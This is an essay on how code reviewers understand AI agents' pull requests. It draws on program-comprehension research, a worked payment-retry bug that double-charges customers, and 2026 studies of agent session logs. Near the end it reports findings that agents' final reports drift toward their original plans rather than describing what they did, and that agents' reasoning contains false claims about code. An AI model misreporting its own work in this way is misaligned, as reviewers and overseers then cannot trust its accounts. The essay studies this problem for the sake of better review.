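A pull request from an agent makes top-down reading easy. The description supplies the primary hypothesis, and conventional code supplies the beacons. Deimel and Naveda cite a 1979 textbook that says people can usually read well-documented code top-down but have to read poorly documented code bottom-up. A clear description therefore lets even a reviewer new to the code begin with expectations. Reviewers also seem to compare changes with their expectations as a normal part of the job, since the ten experienced reviewers whom Wurzel Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues (2025) observed for *Code Review Comprehension* did so.

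Conventional code can mislead readers because it contains the same beacons whether or not its logic is right. Both versions of the shop's function contain `MAX_RETRIES`. The description may well say "retries each payment up to three times", and the constant on line 1 will seem to confirm it.

When the agent has written both the description and the code, a match between them is weak evidence that the change does what the shop needs. If the agent misunderstood the request, the two will probably agree and both be wrong. Deimel and Naveda warned readers as early as 1990 that code and comments might both be mistaken.

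Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that faults are harder to see in generated code than in code people write. People make many kinds of mistakes, such as slipping, forgetting something, misreading a specification or overloading their memory, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author has a fair chance of noticing them. A language model produces a series of probable next tokens (words or pieces of words), so its code looks plausible even when it is faulty.

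Spinellis also argues that reviewers are poor judges of their own understanding. He points to the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism in much more detail than they do. In the original study, students overrated how well they could explain things like can openers and sewing machines. He suggests the same could apply to algorithms and software designs. If so, this matters a great deal for top-down reading, because readers stop searching when they feel satisfied. When the tests already pass, a reviewer can miss a gap in their understanding that they would have discovered while writing the code without AI help, since they couldn't have made a non-trivial change work without understanding the code around it.

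Spinellis offers an argument rather than a measurement, and the part about plausibility needs some qualification. Writing `>` where `>=` belongs is a very common human mistake, and it looks just as plausible when a colleague makes it. Coding agents also do more than generate probable tokens, since they run tests and revise their code. Testing removes many of the faults that affect ordinary cases and leaves those that affect rare ones, but the same is true for human code.

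Faults could still be harder to find in an agent's code than in a colleague's if they come with fewer other signs of trouble. A colleague who is confused about a problem often writes confusing code, with a clumsy loop or a vague name, and a reviewer who notices this can slow down. If an agent writes equally tidy code whether or not its logic is right, the reviewer has no such sign to notice. Researchers could test this by planting the same faults in tidy and untidy code and counting how many faults reviewers find in each.

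The same experiments are also the main argument for conventional code. Experts understand plan-like code best, and beacons save them work. Many conventional functions are correct, and reviewers will understand those faster and with fewer mistakes than unusual ones. Asking agents to write less conventional code so that reviewers pay attention would make every correct function harder to read. Whether convention helps overall probably depends on how reviewers use the time they save. They will find more faults if they spend it checking boundary values and the code that the change calls, but they will miss faults like the one on line 8 if they approve the change sooner instead.

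Applying this to agents is an inference that assumes they write conventional code. That is a reasonable guess, since they learn from large amounts of human code, but it may hold much better for some languages and projects than for others.

Even code that follows general conventions can mislead people in a particular project. For example, "failed" is a false beacon if the shop's older code also uses it for payments where the bank's reply went missing. Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, warned that understanding "can go awry when it is based on purely local clues". In their study, professionals changing a Fortran program of about 250 lines sometimes misread plans whose parts were in different places. The shop's change is also spread out, covering nine files and depending on a tenth.

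Top-down reading can still lead a reviewer to that tenth file, if they know enough about payments. Tiemens notes that a reader's knowledge of the subject affects the quality of their high-level hypotheses. Someone who has built payment systems would expect each charge to carry a unique key, so that the bank can recognise a repeated request and ignore it. If they couldn't find the key in the pull request, they would have a reason to open the older function. A reviewer without this experience could read all 400 lines carefully and never think to look for a key, because nothing in those lines would prompt them to.

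## Choosing a direction and deciding how much to read

Most readers use both directions in one sitting. Someone reviewing the shop's pull request might guess what the code does from the name `payments_due_for_retry`, get stuck on `60 * 2 ** p.retries`, work out its value for one retry and then for two, and return to the guess. The bottom-up and top-down accounts each describe part of this process, but neither explains when a reader changes direction or how much of the program they read before they act.

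### Letovsky's opportunistic reader

In 1986 Stanley Letovsky proposed a model that allows for both directions. As von Mayrhauser and Vans describe it, the reader starts with a knowledge base of what they already know about programming and the program's subject, including plans and rules of discourse. They build a mental model of the particular program through an assimilation process, matching code and documents against the knowledge base and adding the results.

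The mental model has three layers:

| Layer | What it contains | In the shop's pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The program's goals | Retry a failed payment up to three times, and never charge anyone twice |
| Implementation | Functions and data | `payments_due_for_retry`, `charge`, `last_try` |
| Annotation | Links from each goal to the code that achieves it | "Up to three times" belongs to the comparison with `MAX_RETRIES` |

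The reader may be missing some links between goals and code. They may know that the shop must not charge anyone twice but not have found the code that prevents it, or they may see a line of code and not know which goal it serves. Letovsky calls an unresolved link a "dangling purpose".

The layers are a useful way to describe a shallow review. A pull request gives the reviewer much of the specification in its description and much of the implementation in its diff, so both layers can feel full after a quick read. The reviewer still has to make the links. (Researchers have since adapted Letovsky's model to code review.)

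The programmers Letovsky studied filled gaps in their understanding by making conjectures, which he sorted into three kinds. A why conjecture is about the purpose of a function or design choice, such as why the wait doubles. A how conjecture is about how the program achieves a goal, such as not charging twice. A what conjecture is about what something is, such as whether `last_try` is a time in seconds. Some conjectures were wild guesses, and others were close to certain.

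Letovsky described readers as opportunists who do whatever they think will teach them most at that moment. If a name suggests a good guess, they work down from that guess. Otherwise, they read the code line by line. This account is believable but hard to test, because almost any sequence of steps could have looked like the best choice to the reader at the time. Von Mayrhauser and Vans also point out that Letovsky gave no details of how assimilation works.

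### Switching between levels

Von Mayrhauser and Vans's integrated model combines Pennington's two models with the plan-based account of Soloway, Adelson and Ehrlich. In it, the situation model describes the code as an algorithm. A third model, the domain model, describes the application, and the reader builds it top-down. The reader draws on a knowledge base for all three models.

The reader can work on any of the three models at any time. Suppose someone building the program model notices a swap inside a loop. They guess that it's a sort and switch to the domain model to work out what else a sort would need. While looking for those parts, they find code they don't recognise and go back to reading statements. They can use what they have built at one level when working at the others.

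The evidence comes from watching people work on real systems. In *Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software* (Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo, 1999), four professional maintainers thought aloud for about two hours each while they investigated bugs in software of at least 40,000 lines. The researchers classified everything the maintainers said as an action at one of the three levels.

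| Maintainer's background | Share of actions at the domain level | Switches between levels |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the language but not the subject, and had some knowledge of the code | 14% | 118 |
| Knew the subject but not the language or the code | 34% | 192 |
| Knew the subject but not the language, and had a little knowledge of the code | 37% | 127 |
| Knew the subject but not the language, and had maintained this software before | 47% | 125 |

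Together the maintainers switched levels 562 times in 1,485 actions, or once every two or three actions. This is strong evidence against any theory in which people read large programs in only one direction. The differences between the maintainers are much weaker evidence, since each worked on a different system with a different bug, but it makes sense that the one who didn't know the subject stayed closest to the code. The researchers also sorted the transcripts into the levels of their own model, so the study couldn't easily have shown that those were the wrong levels.

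The hypothesis counts are more relevant to review. The maintainers formed or revised a hypothesis 206 times, confirmed one aloud 83 times and rejected one 15 times. They seem to have left around half of their hypotheses unsettled, though this is a rough estimate because the 206 includes revisions and people can confirm a hypothesis silently. Vans and colleagues counted a hypothesis as abandoned if the maintainer decided that it was irrelevant or too much trouble to check, or never came back to it. The maintainers also ran code in their heads only 14 times. So professionals fixing real bugs in large systems went ahead on many guesses they hadn't checked.

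### The Littman experiment

How much people read before they act may matter more than the direction they read in. *Mental models and software maintenance* (Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987) analysed videotapes of experienced programmers adding a feature to a personnel database program. Later researchers usually call this the Littman study, after co-author David Littman.

The programmers followed either a systematic or an as-needed strategy. Those using the systematic strategy traced data through the whole program, running it in their heads from one subroutine to the next, before they made any changes. Those using the as-needed strategy tried to find the places that had to change and studied only those. *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension* (Koenemann and Robertson, 1991) reports that the two strategies were equally common.

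The systematic readers modified the program more successfully. Corritore and Wiedenbeck summarise the Littman study's explanation, which is that systematic reading made it easier to notice causal interactions between the code at the centre of the change and code elsewhere. In these interactions, one part of the program affects what another part does when it runs, although the two may be many pages apart.

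Letovsky and Soloway, from the same research group, studied scattered plans and gave examples of how programmers miss them. They gave six participants up to 90 minutes to add a command that would restore a deleted record to a personnel database, and three finished in time.

One of the six used the existing routine for deleting a record as a template. One line of it added one to a counter, which the documentation described as the number of changes to the database in the current session. He asked himself whether restoring a record was a change, said "I guess so", and copied the line. But the main routine, which he wasn't looking at, used the counter only to decide whether to save the database at the end of the session. Restoring a record undoes a change, so his code should have subtracted one. Because it added one instead, the program saved the database when nothing in it had changed.

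Another line in the same routine set a pointer to zero after a deletion. Four of the six programmers were visibly puzzled by it. One of them followed the value forward through the program until he found that the line stopped the search routine from reusing the deleted record in the next command. A more experienced programmer explained the line immediately. He thought zero was right because the documentation said it meant "no such record", and the record had just been deleted. His explanation was plausible but wrong, and his version of the program made unnecessary searches as a result.

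Neither mistake did much harm. Both programmers had documentation that some participants called better than average, but it described what each variable contained, not what the program used it for. Letovsky and Soloway concluded that programmers are most likely to trust an unchecked assumption when it is very plausible, seems unimportant, and looks like a lot of work to check.

The Littman result calls for some caution because the programmers chose their own strategies. The more careful or more able ones may have chosen to read everything, and would have done better anyway. Ruling this out would require assigning strategies at random. Think-aloud studies also tend to have few participants, as Letovsky and Soloway say of their own. But the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on comparing the groups. The programmer who copied the counter line went wrong because the line that explained it was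 in a routine he wasn't reading.

### Can anyone read a large program systematically?

The main objection to the systematic strategy is that it only works on small programs. At the pace Pennington set for her 200-line program, 40,000 lines would take 150 hours. Vans and colleagues call the strategy unrealistic for large programs, although they accept that as-needed reading leaves people with incomplete understanding and makes their changes more error-prone.

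Koenemann and Robertson asked twelve programmers with 4 to 15 years' experience to each make one of four changes to a somewhat larger program, a 636-line Pascal text formatter. The programmers had to request each piece of code or documentation separately and explain why they wanted it.

None of the participants read the code systematically. On average they looked at a fifth of the procedures, containing less than a third of the lines, and nobody looked at more than about half. One participant guessed that a procedure existed and added that they weren't sure what called it and didn't really care. Participants ran code in their heads intensively to understand it only twice across all four tasks.

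Koenemann and Robertson sorted the code by its relevance to the task. Directly relevant code was what the programmer had to change or wanted to copy, and everyone with the same task read much the same parts of it. Code of "strategic" relevance, such as the main program, mostly helped people navigate. Code of intermediate relevance interacted with the directly relevant parts. People studied it only if they noticed the interaction and decided that it mattered, and then in less detail.

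Participants spent much of their time searching for the directly relevant code, which they found reliably without help. A reviewer doesn't have to do this search, because the pull request already shows the changed lines in one place. The reviewer still has to find the interacting code, which as-needed readers are most likely to skip.

As-needed readers also can't judge the relevance of code they don't know about. On average, participants never saw even the names of 24% of the procedures. They generally did well on the changes but missed some interactions with distant code. Koenemann and Robertson thought participants would have noticed most of these immediately if they could have tested their work. That is a reasonable defence of as-needed reading for someone writing a change. It helps a reviewer less, because an agent's pull request usually arrives with its tests already passing, so any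 missed interactions still in it are ones the tests didn't catch.

The method may have made people's reading look narrower than it would normally be. If someone has to ask for each page and justify the request, they may ask for fewer pages. The participants said they had worked in their normal way, but they complained that switching between pieces of information was a burden.

Corritore and Wiedenbeck followed their C and C++ programmers over several tasks and found much broader reading. The programmers spent half an hour studying the program and then made a small practice change. Seven to ten days later they made two more changes. They opened 75% of the files while studying, 46% during the first of the later changes and 39% during the second. By the end they had opened enough files to have potentially seen most of the code. Corritore and Wiedenbeck argue that programmers' reading looks narrow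 in a single task, but that they build up a broad understanding over several.

This is probably right about people who stay with a program, but the experiment's design accounts for part of the effect's size. The experimenters set aside half an hour for studying the program, which an employer may not do. Reading more broadly also had no obvious benefit, since the C programmers opened more files but made no better changes than the C++ programmers. However, the two groups had differently organised programs, so this isn't a clean test of whether reading more helps.

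Later observations of programmers also support the as-needed account. In *Whorf*, Brade, Guzdial and colleagues (1992) report that programmers search as needed even for the scattered parts of a single plan. Soloway worked on both this paper and the earlier Littman study. Twenty years later, Roehm and colleagues observed that professional developers avoided understanding code where they could.

The critics are right that people rarely read large programs systematically, and mostly couldn't. This doesn't contradict the Littman result, which was about how well as-needed readers do. Koenemann and Robertson's participants also missed distant interactions, and a larger program has more places where such interactions can go unnoticed.

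### A correct change that breaks an assumption elsewhere

Suppose that the shop has so far tried to charge each card only once. The agent's pull request adds a function that makes a retry:

```python
# retry.py (in the pull request)
1  def retry_payment(p, now):
2      p.retries += 1
3      p.last_try = now
4      result = charge(p)
5      p.status = result.status
```

Every line does what it should. Line 2 counts the retry, so that the shop can stop after three. Line 3 records the time, because `payments_due_for_retry` measures the wait from `last_try`. If the agent had left line 3 out, the waiting period would be wrong. The function that line 4 calls is in a file that the agent didn't change:

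```python
# bank.py (not in the pull request)
1  def charge(p):
2      key = f"{p.id}-{p.last_try}"
3      return bank.send(p.card, p.amount, key)
```

The bank uses this key to recognise a repeated request. `charge` builds it from the payment's number and the time of the attempt. The number alone would have been enough, but adding the time did no harm while the shop made only one attempt, since `last_try` never changed after that. The function depends on there being only one attempt, which is not documented in the code.

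Now suppose that the bank takes £40 for payment 71 and its reply gets lost. The shop marks the payment as failed and tries again after 60 seconds:

| Time | Key | What the bank does | What the shop records | Total taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | `71-1000` | Takes £40, but the reply gets lost | Failed | £40 |
| 1060 | `71-1060` | Sees a new key and takes £40 | Paid | £80 |

If the key had stayed the same, the bank would have recognised the second request as a repeat and not charged the customer again. Instead the customer pays twice, and the shop's records show a failed attempt followed by a successful payment, as they would if the retry had worked correctly.

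An as-needed reader will probably stop at line 4 of `retry.py`. The name `charge` matches what they expect the function to do, the function is old, and it has worked so far. This fits Letovsky and Soloway's account well, because the assumption that `charge` is safe to call again is plausible and checking it doesn't seem important. The only factor in favor of checking is that it takes little effort, since opening a file takes a second, but nothing on the screen gives the reader a reason to do it.

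The tests may not help either, because only someone who already suspected the problem would think of a test that exposes it. A typical test would use a simulated bank that declines the first request and accepts the second, and the code would pass. To expose the fault, the simulated bank would have to take the money, lose its reply, and then count how many times it had charged the customer.

Even opening the file may not be enough. A reviewer who knows about payments might open `bank.py` to look for a key, find one on line 2, and return to the pull request satisfied. The key is a beacon for protection against double charging, but here it is misleading. To see the fault, the reviewer has to connect line 2 of `bank.py` with line 3 of `retry.py` and notice that the new code changes a value the old code uses to build the key.

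A systematic reader would make this connection by following `last_try` through the program. It takes less work to search the project for every other use of each value that the change modifies. Here, the reader would search for `last_try` and `retries`, and also look at the uses of `status`. This keeps the most useful part of the systematic strategy, tracing data between distant places, without requiring anyone to read everything in between. The search would miss the connection if the older code read the same time from the database under another name, and a common name like `status` might return hundreds of results.

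### What decides how much people read

A reader can choose to study all of a 300-line program but not all of a 40,000-line one, so in a large system they must choose which parts to read thoroughly. The maintainers Vans and colleagues studied read some stretches in order, moving on to the next module in the file 102 times, but they followed the flow of control to another module only 16 times. People can therefore read systematically within a file but only as needed across the system, which is a poor way to find a fault like the shop's.

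Prior knowledge changes what a person needs to read. The maintainer who had worked on the software before had a mental model at all three levels and seemed to be filling in gaps. A reviewer who wrote `bank.py` might remember how it builds the key and see the problem without opening any files. But prior knowledge can go out of date, and it is least likely to help with code that nobody on the team wrote.

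How much of a program a person reads depends on what they are trying to do. Corritore and Wiedenbeck's participants opened three-quarters of the files when their task was to study the program and fewer than half when it was to change something. Systematic and as-needed readers therefore shouldn't be treated as two types of people. Being asked to approve or reject a change is closer to being asked to make one, because it directs attention to the changed lines, so reviewers may explore less of an agent's pull request than they would if asked to study it.

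People also read more when they think a mistake would be serious. One of Koenemann and Robertson's participants asked for an overview of the whole program first because they assumed their employer wanted the job done right rather than fast. The participant said that if the employer had wanted speed, they might have guessed where the relevant code was and gone straight to it. But readers have to estimate how serious a mistake would be before they have seen the code that determines it. A reviewer who sees the shop's change as moving customers' money has good reason to open `bank.py`, while one who sees it as changing the timing of retries has much less reason to.

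## The reasons that code does not record

Suppose the shop's reviewer does open `bank.py`, connects the two files and finds that a retry can charge a customer twice. The obvious repair is to take the time out of the key, so that every attempt at payment 71 has the key `71`. But the code doesn't show why someone put the time there. They may have copied the line from another project without much thought. Or they may have expected the shop to add retries one day, and known that this bank returns its first result whenever a key is repeated. Without the time in the key, retrying a declined payment would then be useless, because the bank would return the original decline every time.

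The reviewer understands every line but still can't choose the repair, because either history would have produced the same code. The bank's documentation might settle the matter, but the reviewer would consult it only if they suspected that the time was there on purpose. They lack the design rationale, the reasons someone wrote the code one way and not another.

### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that no amount of documentation could fully supply the reasons that code leaves out. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge that programmers build up, and that code and documents are by-products. Naur called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about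 it.

A programmer with the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of code deals with, and why the code is as it is. They can also respond sensibly to a request for a change, which requires seeing how the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur held that people recognise such similarities much as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria they could write down, so a longer document wouldn't help.

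His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Even so, several of its major proposals did not use facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length. Instead, group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Group A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

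Group B's compiler turned out well because its programmers could ask group A, which had written the original compiler. Other programmers in the same organisation later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their various additions had made it ineffective.

Naur thought this explained how programs in general decay. Programmers can usually produce the right behaviour in many ways, but only someone with the theory can tell which ones fit the design. The shop could change the key only after the bank has declined a payment, or it could check with the bank before each retry to find out what happened to the last request. Both might pass the same tests, and the better choice depends on how the rest of the shop's code deals with the bank.

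In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice the death only when someone wants a change and nobody can respond intelligently. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with people who have it. Naur called rebuilding it from documents alone "strictly impossible", and advised a new team to throw the old code away and solve the problem from scratch.

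### How much of a theory a reader can rebuild

The main objection is that people inherit code all the time from strangers who have left, and manage to work on it. Naur half concedes this. He says that reviving a program is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original and conflicts with the code, which implies that it can be done. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts most of Naur's argument but thinks the advice to start again is overstated, at least for large programs.

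Tests and change history can supply some of what the code lacks. A test that checks that two attempts have different keys would show the shop's reviewer that someone wanted the keys to differ, but not why. A note in the change history that the bank repeats its first answer would give the reason.

*Knowledge as Code* (2026) takes the opposite position to Naur's. It argues that because coding agents retain nothing between sessions, the theory of a program has to be kept outside them, mainly in the code, where people can inspect and run it. This is a good reason to want the theory in the code, but it doesn't show that code can hold it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) relies on prose instead, arguing that well-composed natural language can convey a theory very effectively.

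The compiler case is some evidence against this view, since group B overlooked facilities that were described in the documentation. But it is only one case, which Naur knew from his own experience or from people involved, and nobody knows what group B would have managed with another six months.

Naur's argument is about knowledge that nobody can write down, the skill of judging whether a change fits. Other knowledge could have been written down but wasn't, such as the reason for the time in the shop's key. One sentence would have recorded that reason, and a sentence is often all that reviewers need.

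### What developers couldn't find out from the code

Field studies at Microsoft suggest that such sentences are usually missing. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, combined two surveys with eleven interviews. They asked developers about 19 possible problems, and the one most often called serious was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code (66%). Fewer had a serious problem understanding code that someone else wrote (56%) or code they wrote themselves a while ago (17%). Most also agreed that it takes a lot of effort to understand why code is implemented the way it is (82%) and what it is trying to accomplish (62%).

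These figures may be too high, because they include people who only "somewhat" agreed and because most of the developers invited didn't reply. The gap between 56% and 17% is harder to dismiss, because the same people answered both questions.

The developers looked for answers in the code first. When trying to understand code, they spent on average 42% of their time reading the source, 20% using a debugger, and 16% looking at the notes and diffs recorded with earlier changes. If that failed, they usually walked down the hall to ask a colleague. Design documents were hard to find and often out of date.

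Developers rarely wrote down the answers they got, so the next person with the same question had to start again. Adding a comment meant going through the whole process of submitting a change. Some also worried that what they had learned wasn't authoritative enough, or that a comment under their name would make them look like the expert.

Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007), in *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, watched seventeen developers in 90-minute sessions and recorded each piece of information they looked for. Venolia (2010), in *The Next IDE*, lists the questions that most often went unanswered, including these:

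| Question | Searches put off or abandoned | Longest search |
|---|---|---|
| What code caused this program state? | 61% | 21 minutes |
| Why was the code implemented this way? | 44% | 21 minutes |
| In what situations does this failure occur? | 41% | 49 minutes |
| What is the program supposed to do? | 15% | 21 minutes |

The figure for "why" comes from only 18 searches. Developers found the reason in five, postponed or abandoned eight, and hadn't finished the other five when the observation ended. Even so, the contrast with the last row makes sense, since people often write down what a program should do. One developer complained that after long design meetings, "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that".

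Developers got information from coworkers more often than from any other source, in 83 of 302 cases (27%), although this includes asking what the coworkers themselves were doing. Ko and colleagues found that questions about design were among those developers most often took to someone else, because in most cases only coworkers had the knowledge. Fifteen of the seventeen developers put off decisions because they lacked that knowledge.

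The one design question that the developers always found an answer to was what a change would imply for the rest of the system. This is also what a reviewer most needs to know. But Ko and colleagues' survey of other developers put the accuracy of such answers in doubt, so an answer that is easy to get may still be wrong.

LaToza's 2025 keynote includes a collection of hard questions about code that he and Brad Myers published in 2010. Rationale was the largest category, with 42 questions. Fifteen of these were versions of "Why wasn't it done this other way?", and nine were about whether something was intentional, accidental or a hack. A reader can't answer the first kind of question from the finished code, because the code doesn't contain the alternative.

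### An agent compared with a human stranger

Someone who takes over a stranger's code, like someone who reviews an agent's pull request, has no memory of writing the code and can't see the alternatives that the author rejected. *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that a pull request shows the outcome of an agent's work but not which files the agent read or which commands it ran. If the agent considered changing `charge` and dropped the idea, the shop's nine files would not show it.

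But an agent's work can leave a record that a person's work rarely does. The session log contains the prompts, commands and file edits, and sometimes the model's reasoning about the task. *AgentLogs* collects 635,886 sessions from public projects on GitHub. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found another 14,789 in chat histories stored by developers in 1,441 public repositories. Whether a reviewer can read the log depends on the tool and on whether the team kept it. *SWE-chat* (2026) describes software that links each session to the resulting changes, but the software's users were early adopters who opted in.

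The prompt is probably the most useful part of the log, because it is direct evidence of what the developer wanted. If the shop's developer wrote "retry failed card payments automatically" and never mentioned lost replies, the reviewer has reason to suspect that nobody told the agent about them. But the prompt won't explain details that the agent chose.

An agent's log might record the reasons for a change, and it may even include the alternatives the agent rejected. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a method for extracting the reasons for a repair from a log that also contains detours and abandoned hypotheses. The method leaves out the abandoned hypotheses. That suits its purpose of checking the patch against the reasoning behind it, but a reviewer who wants to know why the agent didn't do something else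 would need them.

Agents therefore remove most of the effort of writing things down, which deterred the developers at Microsoft, but finding the right passage still takes effort. Ko and colleagues suspected in 2007 that recording design knowledge on demand might work better than recording everything, and an agent's log is closer to recording everything.

An agent also answers questions immediately. Colleagues are often away or busy, and 62% of the developers whom LaToza and colleagues surveyed said that having to switch tasks at the request of teammates or managers was a serious problem. Reviewers don't mind interrupting an agent, so they can ask it many more questions than they might ask a colleague.

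However, when an agent wrote the code, the reviewer can't use a colleague's habits to infer that something is there for a reason. In 2006, 77% of developers said there was a clear distinction between their own code and their teammates', and almost every team had a "historian" who knew where the code came from. If the shop's reviewer knows that `bank.py` was written by a colleague who never adds anything without a reason, they will leave the time in the key until they have asked about it.

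Reviewers know their colleagues' habits better than those of an agent or a stranger. But they may get to know an agent better than they know an occasional human contributor, because they see more of its work. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that different agents change code in different ways, so reviewers can learn an agent's habits, though what they learn may not apply when the team switches to a new model.

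### Whether an agent reports its reasons or composes them

A colleague explaining an old decision can rely on memory, though they may misremember it. An agent in a new session has no memory of the decision, so if the shop's reviewer asks why the function records the time before calling `charge`, it will read the code and suggest a reason, as any stranger could. In the original session, the agent can at least draw on what it wrote before making the edit.

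The explanation reviewers see most often is the pull request description. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* found that agents' descriptions were generally consistent with their edits. That is reassuring about what changed, but an agent could write such a description from the finished code alone, without any record of why it made the change. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) urges companies that build agents to train them to describe intent and rationale instead of just combining the notes on each step.

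*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions. The messages referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model that saw only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a summary should leave things out. More worryingly, the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their final messages resembled the plan rather than what they had done. This would be expected if agents write their reports partly from what they set out to do.

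The study doesn't show how often the reports were false. The researchers had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim. It accepted 66 of 99 claims, while a human reader accepted 36, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts. The study also looked at whether agents describe their actions accurately, which should be easier than giving the reasons for them.

There is better evidence about the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 400 runs in which agents using four open models worked on 100 programming tasks. They traced 127 of the 188 incorrect patches to false claims in this reasoning. In one run, the agent claimed that the existing code handled every email field of a certain kind, when it handled only the first two. When the researchers replayed runs and corrected such a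 claim just before the agent submitted its work, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89% of cases.

So the written reasoning is connected to the code. But this doesn't quite show that the false claim caused the original mistake, because an agent that learns the right fact at the last moment might fix the defect whatever its cause. The other 61 incorrect patches didn't trace back to any false claim.

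A reviewer who wants the agent's actual reasons should therefore trust text written before the edit over an explanation written afterwards, but the earlier text is often unavailable. Wang and colleagues used open models because the full reasoning of commercial ones is typically hidden. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any such reasoning text, with a median length of 40 characters.

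Full reasoning would be hard for a reviewer to use anyway. Wang and colleagues counted 191 checkable claims per run, of which at least 9.6% (about 18) were false. The rate was 13.5% for claims about how the existing code behaved. False claims also appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs and were usually harmless, so a reviewer who finds one hasn't necessarily found a bug.

Another approach is to check the reasons an agent writes afterwards. *Abductive Vibe Coding* (Murphy et al., 2026) proposes having the agent write a rationale for why its finished program is adequate, then turning that rationale into a checklist for the user. If the agent states that the bank repeats its first answer, the reviewer can look this up, regardless of when the agent thought of it. This works for reasons that are facts about the world, but it doesn't help the reviewer tell whether an odd line was intentional.

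### Whether directing an agent builds a theory

If Naur is right that programmers' main product is a theory, it matters whether anyone still forms one when an agent writes the code. One answer is that nobody does, because developers skip the work and language models can't do it. *Holding A Theory*, an essay on Naur, makes the second point, arguing that a model lacks a theory of the program and so tends to extend it in aberrant ways, although it is inhumanly good at following the traces of a theory that others left in the code. That would make a model rather like group B.

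Goedecke disagrees about both the models and the people. He points out that agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works and attempts to test them, and he doesn't believe anyone can debug a million lines of code without a theory. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) offers some support. It recovered properties of the current program, and of versions the agent had yet to write, from the model's internal states. This shows that agents represent the program in some form, but Naur also expected a programmer to be able to justify each part.

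But Goedecke accepts that agents can't keep the theories they build and must start from scratch every session. By Naur's definition, a program whose theory existed only in an agent would die when the session ended. A lasting theory therefore has to be in a person's head, unless *Knowledge as Code* is right that it can be recorded in the code.

Goedecke says his is. He runs two or three agents at once and compares their output with his own model of the system. He rejects about 80% at a glance, reviews the rest carefully, and submits about half of that, so about a tenth of the output ends up in his pull requests. He admits that his theory is less detailed than when he wrote every line. But every programmer's theory leaves out details, such as how the operating system works, and he argues that if he had no theory, he would be accepting most of what the agents wrote.

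This is convincing evidence that he has a theory, but weaker evidence that he got it from directing agents, because he also wrote code by hand for years and may be using what he learned then. The percentages are one engineer's estimates of his own work. Someone who joined a project last month and has only prompted for changes to it might have nothing to compare the output with. Researchers have begun to test this possibility in experiments on developers who prompt. Kosič, in *Code Comprehension Strategies for AI-Assisted Development*, proposes to observe ten experienced developers and compare their strategies with existing AI tools, and expects to find that most of the tools do not explicitly provide for building a model of the system.

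Even if Goedecke is right about himself, his argument doesn't apply to a second reviewer. Much of his work is noticing when an agent has failed to account for something and telling it so. The person who reviews his pull request sees the tenth he kept, but not what he rejected or why, unless they read the log.

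## What a developer understands after prompting an agent

A developer who writes `retry_payment` by hand has to find out how to call `charge`, and may open `bank.py` to check, while one who asks an agent for automatic retries can get the same function without opening any file. If people come to understand code partly by writing it, the developer who prompts should know less about the change than if they had written it, though perhaps more than a stranger would. Several experiments from 2026 measured the difference.

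### Own code, generated code and unseen code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, by Julian Oertel, Jil Klünder and Regina Hebig, makes the most direct comparison. Its 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each received three small Java tasks: removing the last line break from a text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating invoices for different kinds of customer. They solved one by hand and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the third. They had to revise their code until it passed tests. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

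The researchers then planted faults in the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus, reversing a condition or moving a boundary by one. Participants had to look for the faults by reading the code, with four in each solution they had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Nobody had warned them about this test while they were programming.

| | Own code | Code produced with the chat model | Unseen code |
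|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Marks on lines that had no fault | 3 of 127 (2.4%) | 4 of 116 (3.4%) | 17 of 134 (12.7%) |
| Estimated time per fault | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Average time programming | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | None |
| Average time looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Total time | 26 min 44 s | 17 min 4 s | 4 min 8 s |

The times per fault come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. By this measure, generated code was much closer to participants' own code than to unseen code. That is a little surprising, given the participants who said generated code usually felt like unknown code. (Another said the unseen code was easier to follow than their generated code because a person had written it, but a language model had written both.)

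Participants did slightly better with their own code than with generated code. They found 124 of the 140 faults in their own code and 112 of the 140 in the generated code, a difference of about one fault for every three participants. They were also an estimated 22% faster per fault in their own code, but this difference only just reached statistical significance, and the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%.

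The gap between generated and unseen code is larger, but participants had spent 15 minutes on the problem before they searched the generated code. Some of their advantage may have come from knowing the task rather than the code. Someone who had solved the same problem another way might have done nearly as well.

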